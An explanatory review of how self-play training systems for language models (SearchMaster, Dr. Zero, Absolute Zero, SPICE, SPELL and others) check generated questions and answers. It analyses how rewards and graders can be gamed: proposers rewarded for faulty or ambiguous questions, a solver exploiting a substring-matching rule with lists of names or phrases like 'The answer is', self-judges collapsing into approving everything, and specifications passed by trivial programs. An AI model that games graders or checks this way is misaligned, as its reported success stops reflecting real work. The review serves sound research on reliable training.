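1. **Tool use.** The proposer must have searched and opened documents often enough.
2. **Format.** The question, the answer and a chain of at least two items must all be present.
3. **Validity.** The verifier judges whether the question is valid, whether the proposer's rollout supports the answer, and whether the chain makes sense.
4. **Memory.** The verifier tries to answer without tools, and the question fails if it succeeds. This is the closed-book check.

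SearchMaster's third filter does a similar job to Search Self-play's evidence check, but its verifier sees the reference answer and only has to judge it. Search Self-play's checking model has to reach the answer itself. A wrong answer that the proposer supports with a convincing argument might therefore pass SearchMaster's verifier more easily. But that verifier can also reject a badly posed question, whereas Search Self-play's check only compares two answers.

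A rejected question earns the proposer −0.5, 0 or 0.1, depending on which filter it fails. The proposer writes eight questions from each starting document, and GRPO compares their rewards, so a low reward makes similar questions less likely.

### Paying for the shortest successful search

The solver attempts each accepted question eight times. If all or none of the attempts match the reference answer, the proposer earns 0.2. Otherwise it earns

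reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × min(h ÷ 10, 1)

The training program counts the different search queries in each successful attempt, and h is the smallest count. If three attempts succeed, with 4, 7 and 12 queries, then h is 4 and the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. Tan and colleagues use the smallest count because one quick success shows that the question has a shortcut.

The exact solve rate no longer affects the proposer's reward. If seven of eight attempts succeed and the quickest takes nine searches, the proposer gets 0.92, while a zero-sum reward for the same question would be 0.125.

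The rule works poorly when the solver succeeds by a lucky guess. In the earlier example of a faulty question, each attempt has a 5% chance of matching the given answer, so at least one of eight attempts matches it 34% of the time. A solver looking for evidence that doesn't exist may well search ten times before guessing, and if the guess then matches, the question earns the full reward of 1. With that many searches, the faulty question's average reward is about 0.47, slightly more than the 0.44 for a sound question that takes three searches. This reward therefore relies heavily on the filters to keep faulty questions out.

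SearchMaster also penalises opening too many documents. Early in training, opening documents helps the model find answers, so the rewards reinforce it, and the model can learn to open too many. The penalty depends on the ratio of documents opened to searches made. It starts when the ratio passes 1.5 and rises steadily to 0.5 at a ratio of 2.5. If the solver opens 20 documents and makes 10 searches, the ratio is 2 and the penalty is 0.25, so a correct answer earns 0.75 instead of 1. The same penalty applies to the proposer when its question earns the search-depth reward.

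Without the penalty, both roles opened more documents per search as training continued. Tan and colleagues examined late attempts in which the solver opened at least two documents per search. In 56.3% of the extra openings, the solver had already seen the document.

### What SearchMaster's experiments measured

To test the evidence chain, Tan and colleagues used three methods to generate 10,000 questions each from the same 1,000 documents. GLM-5, another company's model, sorted the questions and labelled one invalid if it gave away the answer or if the evidence didn't support it.

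| Proposer | True multi-hop | Pseudo multi-hop | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 24.2% | 47.1% | 28.7% |
| Untrained, evidence-chain prompt | 45.6% | 38.6% | 15.8% |
| Trained, evidence-chain prompt | 78.6% | 15.0% | 6.4% |

Changing the prompt nearly halved the share of invalid questions before any training, and training reduced it further. But the definition of "invalid" doesn't explicitly include questions with several right answers, so the 78.6% may include some of these.

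The second experiment used Qwen3.5-9B and tested the solver on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult search questions with a fixed collection of documents. The plain version of self-play rewarded the proposer most when half of the attempts succeeded.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.12 |
| Plain self-play | 45.18 |
| Plain self-play with the evidence chain | 53.25 |
| Plain self-play with the search-depth reward | 52.89 |
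| Both | 57.71 |
| Both, with the penalty for opening documents | 60.24 |

The evidence chain and the search-depth reward each added 7 or 8 points on its own. The penalty added only 2.5 points, and this gain is less certain because a score near 60 on 830 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, improved from 54.46 to 72.29 with the full method.

The two rewards also led to different questions. In both runs, the shortest successful attempts grew longer at first. They stayed at eight to ten searches under the search-depth reward, but later settled at two or three under the solve-rate reward, because the solver improved and that reward did not favour longer searches.

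These results don't show how much the closed-book check helps, because every trained version, including plain self-play, used the same four filters. The check may account for much of plain self-play's 15-point gain or almost none of it. Measuring its effect would require training a version with only the other three filters.

### Dr. Zero has no filter for validity

Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, rely on the prompt and the reward instead. Their proposer, like SearchMaster's, starts from a document. Its prompt specifies a number of "hops" from one to four, where each hop after the first requires one search, and requires the document or the search results to support every step. The proposer writes both the question and the reference answer. If k of the solver's n attempts match the answer, the proposer earns

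reward = (n − k) ÷ (n − 1), or 0 if k is 0 or n

Dr. Zero has no closed-book check, but its difficulty reward gives nothing for questions that the solver always answers correctly from memory. With five attempts, this reward is 1 for one success, 0.75 for two, 0.5 for three, 0.25 for four and 0 for five. A separate reward gives up to 0.5 for following the required format.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that these measures don't eliminate wrong or ambiguous answers, and the proposer can still be rewarded for questions that have them. Leaving out the format reward, a sound question that the solver gets right 80% of the time earns an average of 0.25. A faulty question earns almost as much, 0.22, if each attempt has a 5% chance of matching the reference answer. A question with two equally good answers earns 0.59 if attempts match the reference answer half the time.

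One of the published examples has a wrong reference answer. The proposer was given a document about Steven Febey, an Australian rules footballer who played for Melbourne. It asked which other Melbourne player appeared in both the 1988 and 2000 grand finals, and gave Robert Harvey as the answer. Harvey played his whole career for another club, St Kilda. The proposer's first search found no suitable player, so it took Harvey's name from memory, searched for it, and concluded that the results confirmed its guess.

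A closed-book check would very likely keep this question, since a model without search is unlikely to answer "Robert Harvey". The evidence check would be more likely to reject it, because the question would pass only if the checking model found a document that puts Harvey in the Melbourne team or made the same mistake as the proposer.

Other examples show how little the requested number of hops guarantees. A two-hop question asks which formula, based on the carbon equivalent, predicts whether a spot weld will fail. The reference answer is "The carbon equivalent formula". A four-hop question asks when the local branch of the Australian Labor Party first sat as the legislative assembly of the Australian Capital Territory. A party isn't an assembly, and one search for the assembly's first sitting would give the reference answer, 1989. (Yue and colleagues chose this last example to illustrate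 a failure.)

Even so, Dr. Zero's solver nearly matched Search-R1, which learns from human-written questions, when Yue and colleagues compared them on seven question-answering benchmarks. Scored by exact match with the reference answers, the 3-billion-parameter versions averaged 32.6 for Dr. Zero and 32.7 for Search-R1, and the 7-billion-parameter versions averaged 37.2 and 38.4. So a solver can evidently learn a good deal from questions that nobody has filtered for validity, at least for benchmarks like these, where most questions need only a few searches.

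However, the gains soon stopped, and the larger model's score fell from its peak in the second of three rounds to 36.0 in the third. Faulty questions could have contributed, but Yue and colleagues also report technical problems that made training unstable, especially for the larger model.

### π-Play uses the proposer's path to teach the solver

π-Play, which Zhang and colleagues released in April 2026, takes its proposer's reward from Dr. Zero and bases its prompt on Dr. Zero's. It has no separate validity filter or closed-book check either. Its main addition is the teacher mentioned earlier, which is the same size as the solver but sees the proposer's searches and reasoning. As the solver writes an attempt, the training program compares the solver's probabilities for each next word with the teacher's, and moves the solver towards the teacher.

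The proposer's path turned out to be much more useful than the answer alone. On a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues compared what different teachers could see:

| What the teacher sees | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 37.9 |
| The reference answer | 37.7 |
| Half of the proposer's path | 39.0 |
| The whole path | 39.6 |

Dr. Zero averaged 38.0 with the same model. π-Play's solver also made fewer searches on these benchmarks, 1.9 per question compared with 2.4. Following mostly nonsensical paths would presumably have hurt the solver, so these results are indirect evidence that many of the questions were sound.

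But a teacher can also make a faulty question more harmful. It guides every attempt, so it could mislead the solver even when no attempt matches the reference answer and GRPO alone would change nothing. The teacher's prompt includes the question about Steven Febey as a worked example, with Robert Harvey as the answer. Zhang and colleagues tell the teacher to copy only the example's style, and reduce the teacher's influence as training proceeds.

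Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the proposer's questions became harder, by giving the same solver questions from different stages of training. A solver from step 50 matched 57.1% of the reference answers on questions the proposer wrote at step 50, but only 45.1% on questions from step 150. They conclude that the proposer had learned to write harder questions, although, as with Search Self-play, an increase in faulty questions could also explain the fall. A solver from step 100 matched 53.3% on the step-150 questions, so training could overcome some of the difficulty. The solver may have become better at searching, or it may have learned to make the same mistakes as the proposer.

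## How are questions checked in code, mathematics and other settings?

Search Self-play has to rely on a model reading documents because no program can decide whether a question about a castle is sound. Some other self-play systems can prove that an answer is right or run a program to find out. Others can only compare the answer with a source text or rely on the model's own opinion.

### Proving that a program is correct

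Programming questions usually come with tests, which cover only a few cases. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that should recognise prime numbers. If the only test is whether it returns true for 3, a program that returns true for 3 and false for everything else will pass. A solver trained with tests can learn to write programs like this.

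Wilf and colleagues use formal proof instead. Their proposer writes a specification for Verus, a tool that proves facts about programs in the language Rust. A specification states which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. One of their examples, for finding the largest number in a list, has three conditions:

1. The list contains at least one number.
2. No number in the list is larger than the result.
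3. Some number in the list is equal to the result.

The solver writes a program and any extra statements that Verus needs for the proof. If Verus accepts the program, the program meets the specification for every allowed input.

This property is called *soundness*. Let Y be the set of programs that meet the specification and Z the set that the verifier accepts. Then

sound: every program in Z is also in Y

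complete: every program in Y is also in Z

Verus is sound if it and the software beneath it have no bugs. It isn't complete, so it may reject a correct program. A theorem from 1953 implies that no general verifier for a full programming language can be both sound and complete. GRPO would train the solver to avoid correct programs that Verus rejects, so Wilf and colleagues train the solver only on programs that Verus accepted.

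A sound verifier removes most of the faults found in search questions. There is no reference answer that could be wrong, and if a specification has many right answers, Verus can accept any of them. If the requirements for the output contradict each other, no program can return a result that meets them, so the solver should never train on that specification. The proposer gets no reward, so it has little reason to write such a specification. It learns only from its prompt, which shows 12 earlier specifications labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's success.

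But the verifier doesn't check whether a specification is worth meeting. If the proposer omits the third condition in the example above, a program that always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, meets the specification, and Verus would correctly accept it. If the specification allows only lists that are both empty and non-empty, every program meets it, because there is no allowed input on which a program could fail.

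Verus also screens the specifications before the solver sees them, using a stand-in for the missing program. On average, 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed. Removing the screening didn't affect the results, because a malformed specification can't lead to an accepted program, but it made the solver's attempts take 2.1 times as much computing. Wilf and colleagues say the screening also tests whether a specification is logically consistent. That seems doubtful, because the stand-in makes Verus accept the program without proof, so contradictory requirements would probably pass too.

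To measure how much the proofs matter, Wilf and colleagues trained a version on everything the solver wrote, whether or not Verus accepted it. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, and training began from 274 existing problems, the Dafny2Verus set. The table shows how often a single attempt produced an accepted program, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
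|---|---|---|---|
| Verified solutions, no new questions | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Self-play, solutions not verified | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Self-play, solutions verified | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |

Without verification, self-play was no better than training on the original problems alone. Search Self-play had a similar result without its evidence check, but that check screens the proposer's questions, whereas this experiment stopped checking the solver's answers.

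### Running the program

Absolute Zero needs only ordinary Python, so it doesn't rely on proofs, which few models can write well, or specifications, which few programmers write. Its proposer writes a program and an input, and running the program on that input produces the output.

A proposed program must run without errors, pass a safety check, and give the same output on two runs. The last rule is meant to exclude programs that behave randomly, because they have no single correct output. For example, if a program simulates a coin flip, a solver that predicts "tails" would be marked wrong if the recorded run happened to give "heads".

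Running a program twice can't prove that it always behaves the same way. A program that outputs the result of a coin toss would pass this check half the time. One that gives a different output on one run in 20 would pass about 90% of the time, but it would do less harm because the recorded output would usually be the common one.

Absolute Zero gives a proposal that breaks the rules a reward of −1, the same as one in the wrong format. This penalty pushes the proposer away from invalid programs, whereas Search Self-play gives a rejected question a reward of zero.

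Running code also helps when a question has several right answers. In one of Absolute Zero's three types of task, the solver is given a program and its output and has to find an input that would produce that output. If the program squares a number and the output is 9, then 3 and −3 are both right. Comparing the solver's answer with a reference answer of 3 would wrongly reject −3, but running the program on −3 shows that it gives 9.

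The third type is less secure. The solver has to work out the program from examples of its behavior, and many programs fit any short list of examples. A solver can therefore succeed with a program that the proposer didn't have in mind, as it can with ordinary tests.

The proposer usually can't make the solver fail by writing something false. It can still write tedious or pointless programs, because running a program shows its output but not whether the solver would learn anything from predicting it.

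In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the method raised the scores of models specialised for code by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Although the training tasks were all programs, average mathematics scores also rose, by 15.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter code model and 10.9 for the general model of the same size. Training with a check that works in only one subject can therefore improve performance in another.

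### When the proposer writes the tests

Running code is a much weaker check if the model writes the expected outputs. In Self-Questioning Language Models, the proposer describes a programming problem in words and writes five tests, each with an input and an expected output. Nobody runs a correct program to confirm those outputs. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the proposer's reward is 1 if the program passes some tests but not all.

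This rule can reward the proposer for a problem with a faulty test. Suppose the solver writes a correct program for a sound problem. If all five tests are right, the program passes them all and the proposer earns nothing. If one test is wrong, the program passes only four and the proposer earns the full reward. As the solver improves, a problem with one wrong test becomes an easy way for the proposer to earn the reward. The solver earns 0.8 for its correct program, and could earn more only by reproducing the test's error.

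Chen and colleagues don't report how often the tests were wrong. Their 3-billion-parameter code model improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on 123 problems from the Codeforces programming contests, so the tests must have been of some use. But the 39.1% is the average of the best scores that three runs reached on those problems during training, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would be in practice. The same applies to their results in arithmetic and algebra.

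### Hiding the source document

Most knowledge can't be put into a proof or a program. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents as the source of knowledge instead. The proposer receives a passage from one of 20,000 documents, writes a question about it and takes the reference answer from the text. The solver sees only the question and has no search tool, so it must answer from memory and reasoning.

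Hiding the passage from the solver solves a problem with using one model for both roles. Without a document, the proposer has no information that the solver lacks. To make the solver fail, it can try either setting a longer calculation or chain of reasoning, which it may get wrong itself, or writing a faulty question. Liu and colleagues argue that models in this position also drift towards simpler and more repetitive questions.

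Letting the proposer read a document that the solver can't see is a safer way to make questions hard. Suppose the passage names Edwin Lutyens as the architect of Castle Drogo, and the model doesn't remember this. "Who was the architect of Castle Drogo?" is then easy for the proposer and hard for the solver. Hiding the passage makes the question harder without making it unsound or its answer false.

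The drawback is that the solver may be unable to work out the answer. If the proposer asks for a figure from a table in an obscure report, the solver can only guess. The proposer is therefore prompted to write questions that someone could solve without the document, and to test them itself.

No other part of SPICE tests this. Liu and colleagues count a question as valid if it has the right format and a program can extract its parts. A question would therefore pass even if the proposer had misread the answer, and so would "What did the author conclude?", which makes no sense without the document. SPICE has nothing like the evidence check, so using a document makes a true answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

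The reward discourages some faulty questions. If p is the share of the solver's eight attempts that match the reference answer, a valid question earns

reward = exp(−(V − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02), where V = p(1 − p)

The question's reward is 1 when half of the eight attempts match, 0.37 when one does, and 0.04 when none do. An invalid question gets −0.1.

But some of SPICE's questions are multiple choice, with four options. If such a question has no right answer and the solver picks at random, it will match the reference answer a quarter of the time. The question then earns an average reward of about 0.68, while a sound question that the solver gets right 80% of the time earns only about 0.57. Multiple choice makes answers in any subject easy to mark, but frequent lucky guesses can make a bad question look suitably difficult.

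### Using the open web

SPICE depends on a good collection of documents, which some subjects don't have. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WIST*, use the open web instead. Someone supplies the name of a subject, and the model divides it into narrower topics, for example

Mathematics → Calculus → Differential Equations → Method of Undetermined Coefficients

Each new topic above the last level must resemble the title of a Wikipedia article, which makes it harder for the model to invent a branch of mathematics. The program then searches the web for the last topic in the chain. It discards pages from unwanted sites, pages with unrelated titles, and near-duplicates, and strips clutter such as menus and advertisements from the rest. The proposer writes questions from one of the remaining pages, and the solver answers them without seeing the page, as in SPICE.

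These filters check a page's relevance and readability but not its accuracy, so a mistake on a web page can become a reference answer. The choice of topics could make this worse. WIST returns more often to topics whose questions the solver answers correctly in three, four or five of eight attempts. A topic with confusing or unreliable pages could produce the same pattern as one the solver is just beginning to understand.

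Li and colleagues compared WIST with SPICE and with R-Zero, which uses no documents. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning:

| Model | Before | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 46.2 | 47.5 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
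| OctoThinker-8B | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

Documents helped less than one might expect. SPICE beat R-Zero by 0.5 to 2.7 points, and R-Zero achieved most of the improvement without any outside source. The comparison may be a little unfair to SPICE. Its code wasn't public, so Li and colleagues wrote their own version and trained it for 50 steps, while Liu and colleagues trained the original for 640. The original raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 9.1 points and Qwen3-8B-Base by 5.7, compared with 8.5 and 3.9 for Li and colleagues' version.

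In medicine, documents mattered much more for the larger models. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 40.2 on three sets of medical questions before training, 45.1 after R-Zero, 53.1 after SPICE with medical papers, and 55.0 after WIST. This makes sense because a model can't work out which drug treats a disease the way it can often work out a mathematical answer it has never seen. The 4-billion-parameter model gained less than 2 points with every method.

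The smallest model in the main comparison, OctoThinker-3B, was the only one that did better with SPICE than with WIST. Li and colleagues suggest that small models are more easily misled by noise on the web and choose less useful topics. In a separate test, the full set of web filters raised average scores by 0.5 to 1.7 points compared with only removing clutter from the pages.

### Letting the solver vote

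When there is no document or program to check against, a method can use only the model's own answers. Self-Questioning Language Models takes a vote among those answers for arithmetic and algebra, and R-Zero does the same for mathematics in general.

Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if the solver is wrong more often than right. If the solver gets a question right in 40% of its attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the others, the right answer will usually win. But if it makes the same mistake in the other 60%, the right answer wins a vote among nine attempts only 27% of the time, so the vote usually reinforces the mistake.

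One of the examples that Chen and colleagues publish shows how a shared error could arise. After 20 training steps, the proposer wrote the problem

384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111

The solver calculated 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. Many training exercises have whole-number answers, so several attempts could easily make the same mistake. If they did, 235 would become the reference answer, and the solver would learn to drop the decimals.

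Very few attempts can also decide the vote. Chen and colleagues use four attempts for each question, and the proposer earns 1 unless all four agree or all four differ. If two attempts agree and the other two give different answers, the proposer gets the full reward, and the answer with two votes becomes the reference answer. They acknowledge that when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, nothing inside the system can correct it.

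*AERO* (2026) found that voted answers, which served as the reference answers, became less accurate as questions got harder over five rounds of self-play with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. By the last round, only 35.06% of them were right. The correction method that *AERO* proposes in place of voting was more accurate in every round, but its accuracy also fell.

R-Zero probably faces a similar decline, because its proposer also learns to write questions on which the solver's answers disagree. Its filter discards questions on which 8 or more of the 10 answers agree, even though their majority answers are the most likely to be right. So the questions that give GRPO the most contrast between answers tend to have less reliable reference answers than easy questions do.

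R-Zero's strong result in Li and colleagues' comparison is therefore a little surprising. Perhaps its voted answers stayed accurate enough over only three rounds. Some of the gain may also come from learning things that don't depend on correct answers, such as how to format a final answer. Neither explanation is a reason to expect voting to keep working if the questions became much harder.

### Training a model to judge

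A vote requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. For longer answers, a judge has to decide whether two different wordings mean the same thing. Search Self-play uses a fixed model as the judge, while *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to propose questions, answer them and judge the answers.

SPELL trains models to read long documents. The proposer receives a few documents from a group and writes a question with a reference answer. The solver receives the question with the whole group. The judge compares the solver's answer with the reference answer eight times, and the majority verdict determines whether the answer counts as correct.

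In early experiments, Yang and colleagues trained the judge with a self-consistency reward. Each of the eight judgments earned 1 if it agreed with the majority and 0 if it didn't. The judge's errors built up until it marked every answer correct.

The GRPO arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer is wrong, but five of the eight judgments approve it. Those five have an advantage of about +0.8, and the three that correctly reject it have about −1.3, so training makes approval more likely. Once all eight approve, every judgment earns 1 and every advantage is zero, so training does not correct the judge even though it is wrong every time. The solver then receives full reward for anything it writes.

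Yang and colleagues solved this by checking the judge against a simple rule, which marks an answer correct if it contains the complete reference answer, word for word. On questions that the rule can mark reliably, the judge learns from its votes only when the majority agrees with the rule. In the example above, the rule would normally reject the wrong answer, so the five mistaken judgments wouldn't be reinforced. What the judge learns on these questions should carry over to answers worded differently from the reference, which the rule can't mark.

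They tested several versions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using six benchmarks with long documents:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2 |
| Rule only, no judge | 44.0 |
| Judge trained on its own votes | 45.7 |
| Judge never trained | 46.8 |
| Judge tied to the rule | 47.2 |

Training the judge on its own votes gave worse results than not training it. Tying its training to the rule raised the average by only 0.4 points over an untrained judge, so most of the benefit came from having a judge at all. Replacing the rule with a much larger outside model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same average of 47.2.

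The rule can also be exploited, because it only checks whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the response, and the solver earns 1 if either the rule or the judge approves. A solver that replied "Otis Williams, David Ruffin or Terry Weeks" would satisfy the rule whenever the reference answer was one of those three names. An earlier version did the reverse, accepting any response that was part of the reference answer, and the solver learned to exploit it with short phrases such as "The answer is".

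SPELL also includes a closed-book check, and a question that fails it earns the proposer −0.5. When Yang and colleagues removed this check, the average score fell from 47.2 to 46.2. The effect was small and uneven, with scores rising by 1.2 points on financial questions and falling by 3.0 on multi-hop questions.

Even a perfect judge would leave the proposer plenty of room, because it only compares the solver's answer with the reference answer. In the Dr. Zero example, where the proposer wrongly named Robert Harvey as a Melbourne player, a perfect judge would have marked "Robert Harvey" correct. The table sets out what each method guarantees and which faults remain:

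| Check | What it guarantees | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | An accepted program meets the specification for every allowed input | Specifications that are trivial or leave out a condition |
| Running the program | The reference answer is an output that the program really produced | Programs that behave randomly but agree twice, and pointless programs |
| Tests from the proposer | The solver's program passes those particular tests | Wrong tests, and tests that miss important cases |
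| Hidden document | The proposer had a text from which to take the answer | Misread or false texts, and questions that make no sense without the document |
| Majority vote | The reference answer is the solver's most common answer | Mistakes that most attempts share, and questions with several right answers |
| Judge tied to a rule | On answers the rule can mark, the judge learns only from votes that agree with it | Wrong reference answers, and responses that list several possible answers |

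## Is it safer to filter faulty questions out or to change the reward?

A self-play system can use a gate to keep faulty questions out of training, or it can let them in and rely on the reward to limit the damage. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the gate and the rewards separately. Every run with a strict gate learned, whatever the rewards, and on Python programs every run without one collapsed. This is good evidence for filtering, but it comes from one small model and two tasks. In one case from Search Self-play, the wrong reward ruined training despite a strict gate.

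### Seven combinations of gate and reward

A single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, is both proposer and solver. As in Absolute Zero's simplest task, the proposer writes a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. When the gate is on, a program enters the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. Otherwise, any proposal in a readable format gets in.

The solver gets one of two rewards. A grounded reward is 1 if the solver predicts the real output and 0 otherwise. A self-consistency reward is the share of the solver's 16 attempts that gave the same answer, so if an answer appears 12 times, each of those attempts earns 0.75, whether or not the answer is right.

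The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solve rate. For a grounded proposer, the training program checks the solver's answers against the real output of the proposer's program. For an ungrounded one, it checks them against the output the proposer claimed.

Pu and colleagues repeated the runs in a tiny language of their own. It has 15 operators, such as ADD, MAX and an if-then-else, and two whole-number variables. Every expression gives a whole number or an error. The language was new to the model, so familiarity with Python can't explain the results there.

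| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
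| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In the Python results, a solver that got no feedback on whether its answers were right did almost as well as one that did, as long as the gate was on. Without the gate, even a fully grounded system ended up far worse than the untrained model. The results were similar on two other tests, in which the model had to work out a program's input or write code.

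The differences in the tiny language are smaller, and its test had only 150 items, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. This makes it hard to distinguish the two ungated runs with a grounded solver from the untrained model, or the better of those two runs from the gated runs. Pu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

### Two routes to collapse

With a self-consistency reward, the solver collapses by agreeing with itself. Sixteen identical answers earn the maximum reward whether or not they are correct, and every advantage is then zero, so training no longer corrects the solver. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the solver's reward for agreement and its true accuracy. In the ungated Python runs, this gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the attempts nearly all agreed and were nearly all wrong.

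The same loop can occur without a proposer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it in a system that trains on given questions, where each time a wrong answer wins the vote, it becomes more likely to win the next one.

Filtering out faulty questions probably helps, even though the fault seems to be in the marking, because a vote can find the right answer only if there is one. If a program crashes or prints something different each time, the solver's habitual answer can win the vote. Pu and colleagues found that agreement was easiest to reach on ambiguous programs, and the reward gave faulty questions more weight than sound ones.

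Grounded solvers collapsed in a different way. Without the gate, the proposer began to write programs whose output can change from run to run. For example, Python can print the words in a set in a different order each time. As with the simulated coin flip, even a solver that reasons perfectly will often get no reward, and the proposer gains from each failure.

The tiny language has no such programs, because each expression that works has exactly one value. Grounded solvers therefore survived without a separate gate. Solvers with the self-consistency reward still got worse, since they could agree on a wrong number. So the claim that no reward is enough without a gate holds for Python but not for a language in which every accepted question has a definite answer. English is much more like Python in this respect. The question "Temptations singer" has several possible answers, and the reference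 answer is just the one the proposer started with.

### A better-informed proposer can speed up the collapse

Among the ungated Python runs with a self-consistency solver, the one with a grounded proposer collapsed faster, although one would expect a proposer that knows the real outputs to help. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They think that a grounded proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver reaches agreement most easily, and the solver is rewarded only for agreement.

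This explanation seems incomplete. With the gate on, every program was clean in the relevant sense, and the same two rewards led to an accuracy of 0.67.

How the two rewards combine may matter more. Suppose a program prints 15 and every solver attempt gives 12. The solver gets full reward because the attempts agree, and the grounded proposer gets full reward because they are all wrong. An ungrounded proposer might also have given 12, since it is the same model as the solver, and would then earn nothing. By this reasoning, grounding the proposer steers it towards questions to which the solver consistently gives the same wrong answer. Nobody seems to have tested this.

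The evidence for the paradox also comes from a single pair of Python runs. In the tiny language, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 0.38 versus 0.18.

### How much can the gate leak?

Pu and colleagues also made the gate leaky, so that a program that failed the check still had a fixed probability of being admitted. They varied this probability from 0 to 100% across runs, all of which used an ungrounded proposer and a self-consistency solver.

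At a leak of 5%, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training questions rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out Python questions fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak of 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%.

An average over a wider mix of tests hid this. At a leak of 40%, the mixed average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so someone watching only that number would have thought that training was doing little but causing no harm. It fell below its starting value only at a leak of 70%. (A comparison with a clean run would have given the game away, since the mixed average there was 0.619.)

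The share of faulty questions in the pool depends on both the leak rate and the fraction of proposals that are sound. If half of all proposals are sound, a 5% leak rate makes about 5% of the accepted questions faulty, and a 40% leak rate makes 29% faulty. If only one proposal in ten is sound, the same leak rates make 31% and 78% faulty.

Pu and colleagues tested whether a leak does harm only early on, while the model is still unsteady. They trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then let the leak rise to 5%. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until step 400, but was 0.420 against 0.674 at step 450 and 0.481 against 0.686 at step 500.

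This is odd, because a 5% leak from the beginning had done almost no harm. New sound questions are scarcer late in training, so leaked ones might make up a larger share of the new questions. The result might also be chance, as each figure comes from one run.

Late in the run with no leak, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training pool. In the fully grounded run with the gate on, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while new problems kept arriving, more slowly until about step 440 while it practised old ones, and then hardly at all. Leaks of up to 20% in the gate didn't increase the usable share. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage of usable questions to a lack of programs at the right difficulty and suggest adding tasks from outside.

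### Wrong marks do less harm on a fixed set of questions

Models can learn from inaccurate marking when the questions are fixed. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 programming problems and, with a set probability, reversed all the test results for a group of attempts. The average score stayed within 1 point of clean training up to a corruption rate of 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. Pu and colleagues cite this work for a tolerance of 15%. There were only 90 test problems, so the true losses could be somewhat larger.

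The arithmetic makes this less surprising. Reversing every mark in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average update is

(1 − p) × clean update − p × clean update = (1 − 2p) × clean update

At a corruption rate of 20%, the average update therefore points in the right direction and is 60% as large as it would be without corruption. PPO-style limits on update size complicate this a little.

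Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, proved a more general threshold for a simplified model of GRPO. It depends on

J = share of right answers marked right − share of wrong answers marked right

J is the average reward for right answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. If J is above zero, right answers become more common until they dominate, and bad marking only slows this down. With J at 0.5, training takes about twice as long. If J is below zero, wrong answers come to dominate. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with corrupted marks, accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of J, as predicted.

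But this threshold applies to each question separately. If a question has a wrong reference answer, right answers never match it and some wrong ones do, so J is negative for that question even if the other questions are perfect. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, so a question with reversed marks would probably be marked correctly the next time. They acknowledge that they didn't test persistent errors, which a proposer produces when it attaches a wrong answer to a question.

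Persistent errors do more harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on questions whose wrong answers stayed wrong. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean data when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were. They also checked a set of supposedly wrong answers from earlier research that had found little harm, and had to remove 16.4% of the set, mostly because the answers were right.

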